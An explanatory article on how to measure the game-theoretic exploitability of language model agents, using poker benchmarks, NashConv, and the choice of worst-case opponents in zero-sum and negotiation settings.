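# Measuring how exploitable language model agents are

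## What exploitability means for an agent with no written strategy

Exploitability, a measure from game theory, is how badly a player can do against an opponent that knows the player's strategy and tries to beat it. Poker researchers have long computed it for programs whose strategy is stored in a file. In a language model agent, a large language model reads instructions and a record of events so far, usually writes out some reasoning, and then acts, for example by making an offer, playing a card or calling another piece of software. Exploitability is harder to measure for such an agent because nobody, including its builders, has written down the strategy it follows.

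The question matters in practice because people increasingly delegate strategic decisions to these agents, and the other party to a deal has every reason to look for weaknesses. The reward for finding one may also grow with the number of copies in use. Foster (2026) points out in *Do Language Models Mix?* that what an opponent learns against one agent could help it against others that run on the same model.

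The *target* is the agent under test, including its model, prompt, memory, tools and sampling settings, since changing any of these can change what the agent does. The *opponent* is the program, trained model or person trying to make the target do badly.

### Games, strategies and the worst case

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to them at each point, and a payoff for every player at every possible ending. Poker, auctions and salary negotiations are all games in this sense. Shuffles and dice rolls count as moves by an extra player called chance, which acts with fixed probabilities.

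An *information state* is everything a player knows when it has to act. In poker, that means the player's own cards, the public cards and the betting so far, so all the deals that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards belong to one information state. The same idea applies to rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once, because the game can be rewritten so that they take turns. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games and game-playing algorithms, explains that one player can write a choice on paper and lay it face down before the other does the same. The second player then moves later but still doesn't know what the first player chose.

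A *strategy* (in machine learning, a *policy*) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every information state the player can face, including those that ordinary opponents never bring about. A *mixed strategy* chooses between actions at random with set probabilities. A *best response* to a strategy is one that earns the most against it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, though it may require mixed strategies.

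In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in chess or two-player poker. *General-sum* games don't have this restriction. A buyer and a seller can both gain from a sale, and both lose if talks collapse. John von Neumann showed in 1928 that for two-player zero-sum games there is a single number, the *value* of the game, that one player can secure and the other can enforce as a limit. One player has a strategy that earns at least the value on average against any opponent, and the other has a strategy that holds the first to no more than the value on average. Either player could announce such a strategy in advance without weakening its guarantee. Outside zero-sum games there is no single worst case of this kind, because the opponent that earns the most for itself may not be the one that hurts the target most.

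Exploitability is the distance between what the target could have secured and what it gets when things go as badly as possible. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the definition for a strategy π in a two-player zero-sum game in this form:

exploitability(π) = v* − u(π, BR(π))

Here v* is the value of the game to the target, BR(π) is the opponent's best response to π, and u(π, BR(π)) is the target's expected payoff against that response. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π guarantees the target at least v* against every opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) expresses the same quantity as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own game value.

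Subtracting from v* matters because many games favour one seat. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, computed a near-perfect strategy for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They found that the dealer's seat is worth between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the game's unit of stakes). A program that breaks even as dealer against its worst-case opponent therefore falls about 0.09 big blinds per hand short of v*.

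### A worked example

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game's value is 0 by symmetry, and the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose the target instead plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
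| Paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The best response is to always play paper, which earns an average of 0.25 points a round. Mixing in other moves lowers that average, so no opponent can do better over the long run. The target's worst-case payoff is therefore −0.25, and its exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 points a round.

An opponent that plays the equilibrium strategy against the same target earns the average of the last column, which is 0. Over a thousand rounds the target would come out roughly even, and the score would not show that another opponent could have taken about 250 points from it. A best response is chosen to beat one particular strategy, and it can be a terrible way to play in general. Anyone who notices that the paper-player always plays paper can switch to scissors and win every round.

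### The two-sided version

Much of the literature reports a different number, called *NashConv*. It belongs to a pair of strategies and adds up the shortfalls of both:

NashConv(π₁, π₂) = [v₁* − u₁(π₁, BR(π₁))] + [v₂* − u₂(BR(π₂), π₂)]

In a zero-sum game, v₁* and v₂* cancel, so NashConv is the sum of what a best responder earns against π₁ and against π₂. Timbers and colleagues note that this is convenient because NashConv does not require the game's value, and computing that value for a large game is in general as hard as solving the game.

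Papers use the terms "NashConv" and "exploitability" inconsistently. *OpenSpiel* and Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result "exploitability", and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also averages over players. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. Two copies of the rock-heavy player have a NashConv of 0.5, and halving it gives the same 0.25 as before. But if the rock-heavy player is paired with an equilibrium player, NashConv drops to 0.25, or 0.125 after halving, even though the rock-heavy player has not changed. The one-sided figure is therefore the right measure for a single target, and anyone comparing published numbers should check whether their definitions differ by a factor of two.

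An agent with low exploitability may also win little from weak opponents, because exploitability measures only its worst-case results. *Position* (2024), a paper on how researchers test language models' understanding of other agents, describes an early experiment in which open-source models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always played rock. The models chose the three moves about equally often. If those choices were properly random, the models were unexploitable, but they only broke even on average, when playing paper would have won every round. In *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), an equilibrium strategy for a miniature poker game earned 0.018 big blinds a hand against an extremely aggressive opponent, while the paper's own agent, trained to adapt to its opponents, earned 0.839.

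### A strategy in a table and a strategy in a prompt

The equilibrium player in that experiment has an explicit strategy, a lookup table that gives the probability of each legal action (fold, call or raise) in every information state. The miniature game, Leduc hold'em, has a six-card deck, two betting rounds and 936 information states. Caen and colleagues computed the table by running a self-play algorithm for a million rounds, until the strategy's exploitability fell below one millionth. Anyone with the table and the rules can calculate the exact best response.

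A table can hold a strategy for a very large game. The hold'em strategy that Bowling and colleagues computed covers a game with about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and the computation used 10.9 terabytes of disk space. The strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so low that after a human lifetime of full-time play against its worst-case opponent, it would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead.

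A language model agent has no table, but it does have a strategy. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, write it out as a chain of three operations. A fixed routine turns the history so far into a prompt. The model samples a piece of text that continues the prompt. A parser then extracts an action from the text. So the probability of action *a* after history *h* is

π(a | h) = the probability that text sampled from the model, given the prompt for h, parses to a

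This gives a probability distribution over actions for every history, which is by definition a strategy. The agent therefore has an exploitability in any game where exploitability is defined, whether or not anyone can compute it. Such a strategy is *implicit*, meaning that the only way to learn it is to query the agent.

The formula also covers the software around the model. If the parser cannot interpret the model's output and the software plays a default move, that default is part of the strategy. If the conversation outgrows the model's context window and the software cuts or summarises the early turns, the agent forgets things it observed, whereas the standard theory assumes that players forget nothing.

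Most current agents write reasoning before they act, which puts a second random draw inside the first. *BACAM* (2026) models each step this way: the model samples a piece of reasoning *r* from the history, and then samples an action from the history and the reasoning together. The probability of an action is then a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written:

π(a | h) = Σᵣ P(r | h) × P(a | h, r)

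*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports an experiment with pairs of histories in which a file was either locked or unlocked. The experimenters took the reasoning the model had written for one version and inserted it into the other. Given reasoning from the unlocked version, the agent moved the locked file in 39 pairs. Swapping the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the decision in at most two pairs. In that task, at least, the reasoning the model happened to write before acting determined its action almost entirely.

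One can also treat the prompt itself as the move. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) defines an equilibrium as a pair of prompts where neither side gains by rewriting its own. Such a pair can still produce poor actions, so it gives no protection against an opponent who is not limited to the permitted prompts.

### What changes when nobody has written the strategy down

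An agent's strategy differs from the poker table in four ways that matter for measurement, and the most obvious is that an outsider can only query it. A query returns one sampled action, whereas the table lists the probabilities. For the commercial models that Foster tested, the providers return summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and they withhold the weights and some of the sampling settings. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that some randomness remains on the provider's side even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely word. Someone who has the weights can read the probability of an action directly if the model answers with a single word and no reasoning. If the model reasons first, the sum above runs over every text it might have written, and nobody can evaluate that. Asking the agent for its strategy isn't enough either, because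 *Failure to Mix* (2025) found models that worked out the correct mixed strategy and then failed to carry it out.

The strategy also depends on the prompt's wording. In game theory, renaming or reordering the moves doesn't change the game. Foster had models play matching pennies, a two-choice game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to differ. When the open-weight model Nemotron answered without reasoning, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. Another model, Gemma 4, reasoned before answering in the symmetric version of the game. As the matching player, it chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, so an opponent who knew the order could have beaten it every time.

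Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two histories can support exactly the same conclusions about the hidden facts and still lead to different action probabilities, because they differ in order, formatting or length. Each phrasing therefore behaves like a separate information state, and there are far more phrasings than poker hands. The problem is worse in a negotiation, because the opponent's messages go into the target's prompt and so the opponent writes part of the wording.

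A poker player folds, calls or raises, but agents built on language models act mostly through natural language, as the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) observes, and no one can list all the sentences a negotiator might send. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by having players choose from a short list of instructions to a language model: which day to propose for a meeting, which of four tones to take when trading fruit, or which of three styles of argument to use in a debate. The model then writes the message, and another language model scores the outcome.

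Restricting the actions this way makes it possible to run standard equilibrium algorithms. Over 200 generated games in each setting, the solver-guided players' average NashConv was 0.024 in debate, 0.010 in scheduling and 0.009 in fruit trading. These low values mean that neither player had much to gain by switching to another item on the list, but they don't measure how much an opponent could gain by writing something that isn't on it. The link between instruction and message was also loose, since in debate a separate model recognised the intended style in only 75 of 100 messages.

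Nothing in how a typical language model agent is built pushes it toward equilibrium. The algorithms that produce the poker tables play against themselves and reduce each player's regret over actions not taken, and exploitability falls toward zero as the computation goes on. Language agents in strategic settings have mostly been optimised to complete tasks instead, as *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) argues in proposing a training method to change this. One exception is the model in *Equilibrium Residuals*, which was trained with a reward of one minus exploitability. But that model receives the payoff matrix as numbers and writes out the probabilities for both players, so it produces an explicit strategy, like the poker tables, that a few lines of code can check.

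*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) poses a more direct challenge. It argues that off-the-shelf reasoning agents can approach equilibrium without special training. The proof assumes that agents update their beliefs about the other player by Bayes' rule and learn, in the long run, to respond nearly optimally to those beliefs. Under these conditions, play in an infinitely repeated game eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium along the path the game actually takes. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that haggles with a stranger once, over twenty messages.

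## Why results against strong opponents do not show the worst case

Researchers usually test a game-playing agent in a tournament against other agents or in matches against one program known to be very strong. Both methods measure the agent's average result against opponents chosen in advance. Exploitability depends on the opponent that does the most damage to this particular agent, and that opponent may not be among them. It need not be a good player in general either, as the example of the player who always chose paper shows.

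A match result does put a floor under exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, for any opponent strategy σ,

exploitability(π) ≥ v* − u(π, σ)

because the best response to π takes at least as much from it as σ does. If the players swap seats equally often, v* averages out to zero. So an agent that loses 16 big blinds per 100 hands to anyone has an exploitability of at least 16 big blinds per 100 hands, sampling error aside. But no match result puts a ceiling on it.

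Suppose five players enter a rock-paper-scissors tournament. One always plays rock, one always plays paper and three always play scissors. The rock player beats three opponents and loses to one, so it finishes first with an average of +0.5 points a round. Yet its exploitability is 1 point a round, the highest the game allows, because paper beats it every time. The paper player finishes last, and an equilibrium player would only have broken even on average.

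### Ten models in a poker tournament

Kaggle's Game Arena is a public platform on which language models play games against each other. Google DeepMind added poker to it in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*), and *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results in September. Ten models played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player can bet any amount up to its whole stack. Each of the 45 pairings played 20,000 hands, for 900,000 in total. The organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

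In two-player hold'em, the dealer posts half a big blind before the deal, and the other player posts a full one. The last two columns below show how often each model raised as the dealer and how often it folded its big blind when the dealer raised.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Raised as dealer | Folded big blind to a raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 92% | 8% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 87% | 22% |
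| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 95% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 88% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 89% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 72% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 53% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 84% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 98% | 21% |

GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each opponent. For the models below it, head-to-head results matched the overall ranking less closely. Grok 4 came third by winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from large wins over weak opponents, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result of the tournament. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash.

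The table suggests why. GPT-5 mini raised with almost every hand as dealer, which is a poor policy against opponents who readily call or reraise. The two Gemini models folded their big blinds more often than anyone else, so the policy was most likely to work against them. GPT-5 mini was a worse player than either, but its policy happened to be close to the best one for beating them. One reason Timbers and colleagues give for distrusting head-to-head results is that results in games with hidden information are often not *transitive*, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

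Whether a model makes a profit in this tournament also depends partly on which other models are in it. The ten scores in the table must add up to zero, and GPT-5 mini accounts for about two-thirds of all the losses. Without GPT-5 mini, the other nine would have averaged zero instead of +10.5.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), which ran 17 models at ten-seat tables for 20,000 hands in December 2025, produced a different ranking from Game Arena. GPT-5.2 came first in both, but Gemini 3 Flash came third in *Poker Agent* and sixth of ten in Game Arena. Some of the difference comes from the format and some from luck. Vals AI reports that the model that finished first in one seating went out early in another, and that the same model's chip count swung widely when only the shuffles changed.

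Game Arena did give its players some chance to exploit each other. They played in blocks of 100 hands and could see the full record of the current block, including both players' cards from every finished hand, but nothing from earlier blocks. The prompt told them to follow game-theoretic play by default and to depart from it only to exploit the opponent. A predictable habit could therefore have hurt a model's results, but only if one of nine other chatbots detected it within 100 hands and found a way to exploit it.

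### A near-equilibrium program as the opponent

One could instead use an opponent that plays almost perfectly. The poker-training company GTO Wizard offers such a test with its program GTO Wizard AI, which computes an approximate Nash equilibrium as it plays. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot, the last winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. A strong professional typically wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

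*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, March 2026) reports results for language models that each played 5,000 hands against this program, with a statistical correction for luck. Every model lost. GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, lost the least, at 16.0 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 30.8. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136.2.

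Three of the Game Arena models also took this test, and they ranked in a different order. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 22.3 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.1. Grok 4, the best of the three in the tournament, lost 60.0, about as much as the 64.6 lost by a dummy player that folded whenever it could. The two tests used different stacks and prompts, and the models in the GTO Wizard test had no record of earlier hands, so we shouldn't expect the numbers to match. But the gap between Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is larger than the reported margins of error and reverses their tournament order. Grok 4 played very aggressively, re-raising 57% of the time when the dealer raised, which evidently won money against weak players and lost money to a strong one.

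The dummy player also shows how much a near-equilibrium opponent can fail to win. A player who knows that the dummy always folds can raise every hand and win half a big blind when the dummy deals and a whole one when it doesn't, which averages 75 big blinds per 100 hands. GTO Wizard AI won only 64.6, presumably because it folded some of its own weak hands before the dummy could fold. Folding those hands is sensible against an unknown opponent, and this program treats every opponent as unknown.

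### Two kinds of mistake

The dummy is an extreme case, since it is hard to play that badly without losing heavily to everyone. A player can make subtler errors and lose nothing by them against a near-equilibrium program, as a simplified last betting round shows.

In a simple poker game with a pot of 1 unit, the target is equally likely to hold the winning hand or a worthless one. It can bet 1 more unit or check, in which case the players show their cards. The opponent's hand beats only the worthless one, and the opponent must call or fold if the target bets. At equilibrium, the target always bets the winning hand and bluffs with half of its worthless ones, and the opponent calls half of all bets. Against that opponent, a bluff wins 1 unit half the time and loses 1 unit half the time, so it earns nothing on average, the same as checking a worthless hand. The target's average result is therefore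 the same however often it bluffs, but an opponent who adjusts can lower that result if the target bluffs too often or too rarely.

| How often the target bluffs with a worthless hand | Target's average against the equilibrium opponent | Target's average against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | 0.50 (opponent folds to every bet) |
| Half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always | 0.75 | 0.50 (opponent calls every bet) |

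Checking the winning hand earns 1 unit, while betting it earns 1.5 on average, so even the equilibrium opponent profits from the check.

Provost and colleagues draw this distinction. An *expected value mistake* is an action that equilibrium play never takes in that situation and that loses money against a perfect opponent, such as checking the winning hand. A *frequency mistake* is an action that equilibrium play sometimes takes, chosen too often or too rarely, such as bluffing at the wrong rate. An equilibrium player mixes two actions only when both earn the same against the equilibrium opponent, since otherwise it would gain by dropping the worse one. The target therefore earns the same with any mixture of the two against an opponent that never leaves equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors all mistakes are frequency mistakes, which is why the rock-heavy player broke even against an equilibrium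 player.

GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so the losses in the benchmark come only from expected value mistakes. Some of these mistakes are basic. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 misread whether its two cards shared a suit, and the error carried through the rest of the hand.

The models also seem to make frequency mistakes that did not hurt their results in this test. When the dealer raised, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only its very best hands and called with nearly all the rest. Like the player in the table who never bluffs, it could be exploited by an opponent who noticed the pattern and folded to the re-raise unless holding a very good hand. Provost and colleagues think that current models are probably highly exploitable, because they pick the action that looks best for the cards they hold and rarely randomise. That is a reasonable guess given how the models play, but the benchmark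 has no opponent that could be used to measure how exploitable they are.

### Later results against the same program

Scores against GTO Wizard AI have improved since March. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, May 2026) tested newer models with and without a rulebook written by experienced poker players. When the rulebook is used, ordinary software works out the situation at each decision, picks the relevant advice and shortens the list of permitted actions, and the model chooses from what remains. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands with a plain prompt and 5.7 with the rulebook. Claude Opus 4.7's losses fell from 17.0 to 8.7, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0.

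These are large gains, and they put all three models ahead of Slumbot's loss of 19.4. How much they reduce exploitability is unknown, since Li and colleagues report only winnings against the one fixed program. One of their control experiments, which ran the rulebook with no language model, is a reason for caution. It used a program that always takes the first permitted action on the list, so anyone with the published code can work out exactly what it will do with any hand. Complete predictability is about the worst property a poker player can have against an opponent who studies it, yet this program lost only 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt and less than Slumbot.

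The scale also has a fixed maximum, a long-run tie, because no player can beat an equilibrium strategy on average once seat advantages even out. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* stated in June 2026 that every major language model had taken the test and none had won. A flawless player wouldn't win either if the program played exactly at equilibrium. And a model that eventually scores zero could be anywhere from unexploitable to as exploitable as a player who never bluffs.

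### Measuring the gap in a small game

In full-sized poker nobody can compute the exact best response to a language model, so we don't know how close a model's losses to GTO Wizard AI are to its worst-case losses. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature game with a six-card deck, the best response is easy to compute if the experimenter can read the agent's action probabilities. Timbers and colleagues trained such an agent for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It then lost an average of 0.72 a game over 1,024 games against a near-equilibrium strategy computed with CFR+, a self-play algorithm that reduces regret.

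After 100,000 games of training, the agent's NashConv was 4.78. A player that chooses legal actions at random has a NashConv of 4.74, so by this measure the trained agent was slightly easier to exploit.

The loss of 0.72 a game is for one seat, whereas the NashConv of 4.78 adds up the worst cases in both seats. The agent lost 0.72 a game in each seat, or 1.44 over the two, so the near-equilibrium opponent won about 30% of what a best response would have won. Comparing 0.72 directly with 4.78 would halve that share to about 15%.

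The share of the worst-case loss that a fixed opponent inflicts depends on the game and on the target's mix of mistakes, which cannot be inferred from a benchmark score. The 30% figure therefore does not justify multiplying every benchmark loss by about three to estimate exploitability. When Timbers and colleagues repeated the comparison in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, the trained agent lost 0.655 a game to the near-equilibrium player. Its NashConv was 1.58, or 0.79 per seat, so the fixed opponent had inflicted more than 80% of the worst-case loss.

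A weaker opponent sometimes wins more from a language model than a stronger one does. In February 2026, Dai, Lin and colleagues played several older language models against four conventional programs, one of which used CFR+ (*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*). Over 100 games of Leduc, GPT-4o lost 8 chips to the CFR+ player and 43 to a program called DMC, which had learned by self-play with no guarantee of being near equilibrium. GPT-4o won 34 and 53 chips from the other two programs. A hundred games is too few to trust any one of these figures, but o4-mini also lost more to DMC (33.5 chips) than to CFR+ (8 chips). This fits the result of Caen and colleagues, whose equilibrium strategy won little from a weak opponent.

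Timbers and colleagues recall that in full-sized poker, a fairly simple attacking program could exploit a surprising number of past winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Those winners had beaten every rival in the field, but none of the rivals had been looking for the winners' particular weaknesses.

One response is to examine each decision instead of relying on the final score. In *Instrumenting Failure* (November 2026), Kingston, Singh and Blair did this for three small open-weight models in five miniature games. They used four opponents, each of which they say "punishes different defects": one that always bets, one trained by self-play, one that plays the equilibrium, and one that tries to infer the model's hidden cards. They also compared the models' actions with equilibrium play at every decision. In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, the equilibrium action depends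 on what the player can see, but in 10 of those the model took the same action whatever it saw. These results come from small models sampled at temperature zero. Across a slightly larger set of combinations, raising the temperature to 0.2 cut the number of such cases from 16 to 5.

Comparing an agent's play with a reference strategy can reveal a fault that no opponent in the test exploited. But the comparison doesn't measure exploitability, because a game can have several equilibria and some departures from the reference strategy barely reduce the agent's payoff.

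The most optimistic evidence comes from a blog post by weyxie, *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*. Weyxie dismisses existing poker benchmarks partly because doing fairly well against a near-equilibrium program "is not that difficult", and tested models in simplified last-round situations, separately against equilibrium play and against opponents that adapted to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did well on both tests when allowed to reason, but poorly without reasoning. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did poorly either way. The post contains no figures, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these results. If they hold up, some recent models can find the right mixture of actions in a problem small enough to reason through, but full-sized poker is much too large for that.

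### What tournaments are still good for

Average results against realistic opponents matter a great deal when an agent will face those opponents. For example, a company whose purchasing agent will mostly deal with other companies' off-the-shelf agents has good reason to care how well its agent does against them, and it would learn little about that from measuring exploitability.

Fixed opponents are useful for tracking progress because the test stays roughly the same from one model to the next. The move from GPT-4's loss of 136.2 big blinds per 100 hands to GPT-5.5's 13.2 with a plain prompt is a real improvement in poker. It came from removing errors that lost many chips, which is necessary but not sufficient for low exploitability. A heavy loss also gives a lower bound on exploitability, without the need to build a special opponent. Grok 4 lost 60.0, so its exploitability under those test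 conditions was at least about that high, within sampling error.

For someone who plans to build an attacker, the odd pairings may be the most valuable part of a tournament. GPT-5 mini's wins over the two Gemini models reveal their habit of folding the big blind, which an attacker could target first. Testers can also run a tournament alongside an exact measurement. Softmax operates a ladder called OS Poker in which AI players compete at four versions of the game, and it reports their exact exploitability in the two smallest, Leduc and the three-card game Kuhn poker. High exploitability in these games is a clear warning, but low exploitability is weaker evidence that an agent is hard to exploit in full hold'em, because it can play six-card Leduc almost perfectly and still have habits that show up only in the larger game.

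## Choosing the opponent that defines the worst case

In Leduc or Kuhn poker, a computer can find the exact best response because the rules define what a best response is. Both games are zero-sum and have a short list of moves, and the single opponent knows the target's strategy but not its cards. Most jobs people give language model agents lack some of these features. Anyone looking for a negotiating agent's worst-case opponent must first decide what that opponent wants, what it may know and how hard it may try. Different decisions can give very different results for the same agent.

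### What the opponent wants

In a zero-sum game, an opponent that maximises its own payoff also minimises the target's. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game where these two aims differ. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the target plays ten rounds of *tit-for-tat*, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. An opponent that always cooperates earns 30 points, and so does the target. An opponent earns the most by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when the target can no longer retaliate. It then earns 32 points and the target gets 27. An opponent does the most harm by defecting in every round. The target then gets nothing in the first round and 1 point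 in each of the other nine, or 9 points in total, while the opponent earns only 14.

So the worst case is either 27 or 9, and the choice affects which agents look robust.

| Target's strategy over ten rounds | Target's points against the opponent that earns the most | Target's points against the most harmful opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 27 | 9 |
| Always defect | 10 | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 |

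Always defecting is the safest strategy against the harmful opponent, since no strategy can guarantee more than 10. It does much worse than tit-for-tat against a self-interested opponent, who has no reason to cooperate with an agent that always defects. A developer who tuned a negotiating agent only against harmful opponents could end up with one that never cooperates.

In cooperative tasks, a harmful opponent can often lower the target's reward just by refusing to do its part. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage. In its example, two players share one reward, and the second player has an action that gives both of them −1 whatever the first player does. As the second player, an opponent whose only aim is to lower the target's reward always plays that action. Every strategy the target could use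 then scores −1, so the result can't be used to judge the target.

To fix this, Lauffer and colleagues admit only opponents that are a best response to some strategy the target might have played. This excludes the sabotaging action but still admits an opponent whose action suits one of the target's two moves and not the other. Against the admitted opponents, a target that mixes those moves equally averages at least 0.5. In zero-sum games the restriction doesn't change the worst case, because the most harmful opponent is already a best response to the target's actual strategy.

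In longer games, the restriction excludes less than one might hope. It still allows an opponent who always defects, because always defecting is a best response to a player who always defects, so the worst case for tit-for-tat stays at 9. It also allows a seller who rejects every offer, because that is a best response to a buyer who makes only terrible offers.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, note that a worst-case guarantee is "not straightforward to define in general-sum games". They trained opponents to maximise their own reward against a *frozen* target, whose weights and prompt stay fixed. That seems right for most commercial uses, since the other party to a sale wants money and gains nothing from the target's ruin. An opponent that aims to harm the target is a better model of a vandal, or of a competitor willing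 to spend money to do damage.

An opponent can also have an aim in between, such as only wanting to finish ahead of the target. Against tit-for-tat, this opponent wins by 5 points whether it defects only in the last round or in all ten, but the target gets 27 points in the first case and 9 in the second. When several plans serve the opponent equally well, it makes sense to use the one that is worst for the target. Testers should also report both players' payoffs, so that readers who prefer another objective can see at least part of the result it would have produced.

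### More messages than anyone can try

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible messages of 100 tokens. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, according to Timbers and colleagues. An opponent that sends ten such messages has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, even before it adapts them to the target's replies.

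If the tester caps the length of messages and the number of turns, the opponent has a finite number of options, and at least one of them has the highest expected payoff. Without such limits, there may be no best option. For example, suppose a buyer accepts any price strictly below $100 and the seller can name any fraction of a cent. No price is best, because the seller can always name a higher one that is still below $100.

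*Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) proves that in many games that repeat forever, including the prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a computer program can carry out have no best response that a program can carry out. That result covers games where later payoffs count for less. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) works out exactly which games have this property when players care about their long-run average payoff instead. Neither result should worry a tester much, because real conversations end and context windows are finite. It is enough to state those limits and count money in whole cents.

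In practice, nobody can still be sure of finding the best message, or recognise it if they happen to find it, so testers settle for an *approximate best response*, the best opponent that a limited search or training run turns up. In a zero-sum game, its gain is a lower bound on exploitability. A tester who tries a million different 100-token messages without doing any damage has tried only one in 10⁴⁹⁴ of the possible messages. That fraction exaggerates the tester's ignorance, since most of the untried messages are gibberish or paraphrases of one another. But a paraphrase may still have a different effect, given how strongly the order and labels of the options affected the models that Foster tested.

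Limiting the opponent to a smaller set of moves makes it easy to search for the worst-case opponent, as in Gemp and colleagues' games, but the result then covers only opponents who use those moves.

### What the opponent knows

The definition of a best response assumes an opponent that knows the target's action probabilities in every situation but cannot see the target's cards. Timbers and colleagues built their attacking program under the same limits, so it could consult the target's strategy while it planned but had to guess at the hidden cards.

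In poker, a player's strategy is separate from their cards, but a language model agent's prompt may contain both its strategy and its private information. If a purchasing agent's instructions include "pay no more than $500", an opponent that reads them learns both how the agent bargains and the limit it needs to hide. The opponent can then ask for $499 and wait. The buyer would lose money because the limit leaked, and the tester would learn little about how well the agent bargains. A tester can separate the strategy from the limit by showing the opponent the prompt with the limit blanked out and drawing a new limit for every conversation.

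| What the opponent knows | What it can do with the knowledge |
|---|---|
| The weights and the prompt | Run a private copy of the target as often as it can afford, and use the model's internal calculations to guide its search |
| The prompt, but not the weights | Rehearse against the same model through the provider's service, subject to fees and usage limits |
| The action probabilities | Calculate an exact best response, if the game is small enough |
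| Past play only | Estimate the target's habits from a record that may be short or out of date |

These kinds of knowledge can't be neatly ranked from least to most useful. An opponent with the weights of a model that reasons before acting still has to estimate the model's action probabilities by sampling, so in a small game it is worse off than an opponent that already has those probabilities.

Foster's matching pennies experiments can be used to compare an opponent that learns from past play with one that knows the probabilities. For each prompt, Foster chose the opponent's action using half of the model's replies and scored it against the other half. When the models had access to a randomizer, this opponent earned 13.7% more than its equilibrium payoff against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, it earned 1.5% less, a difference within the margin of error.

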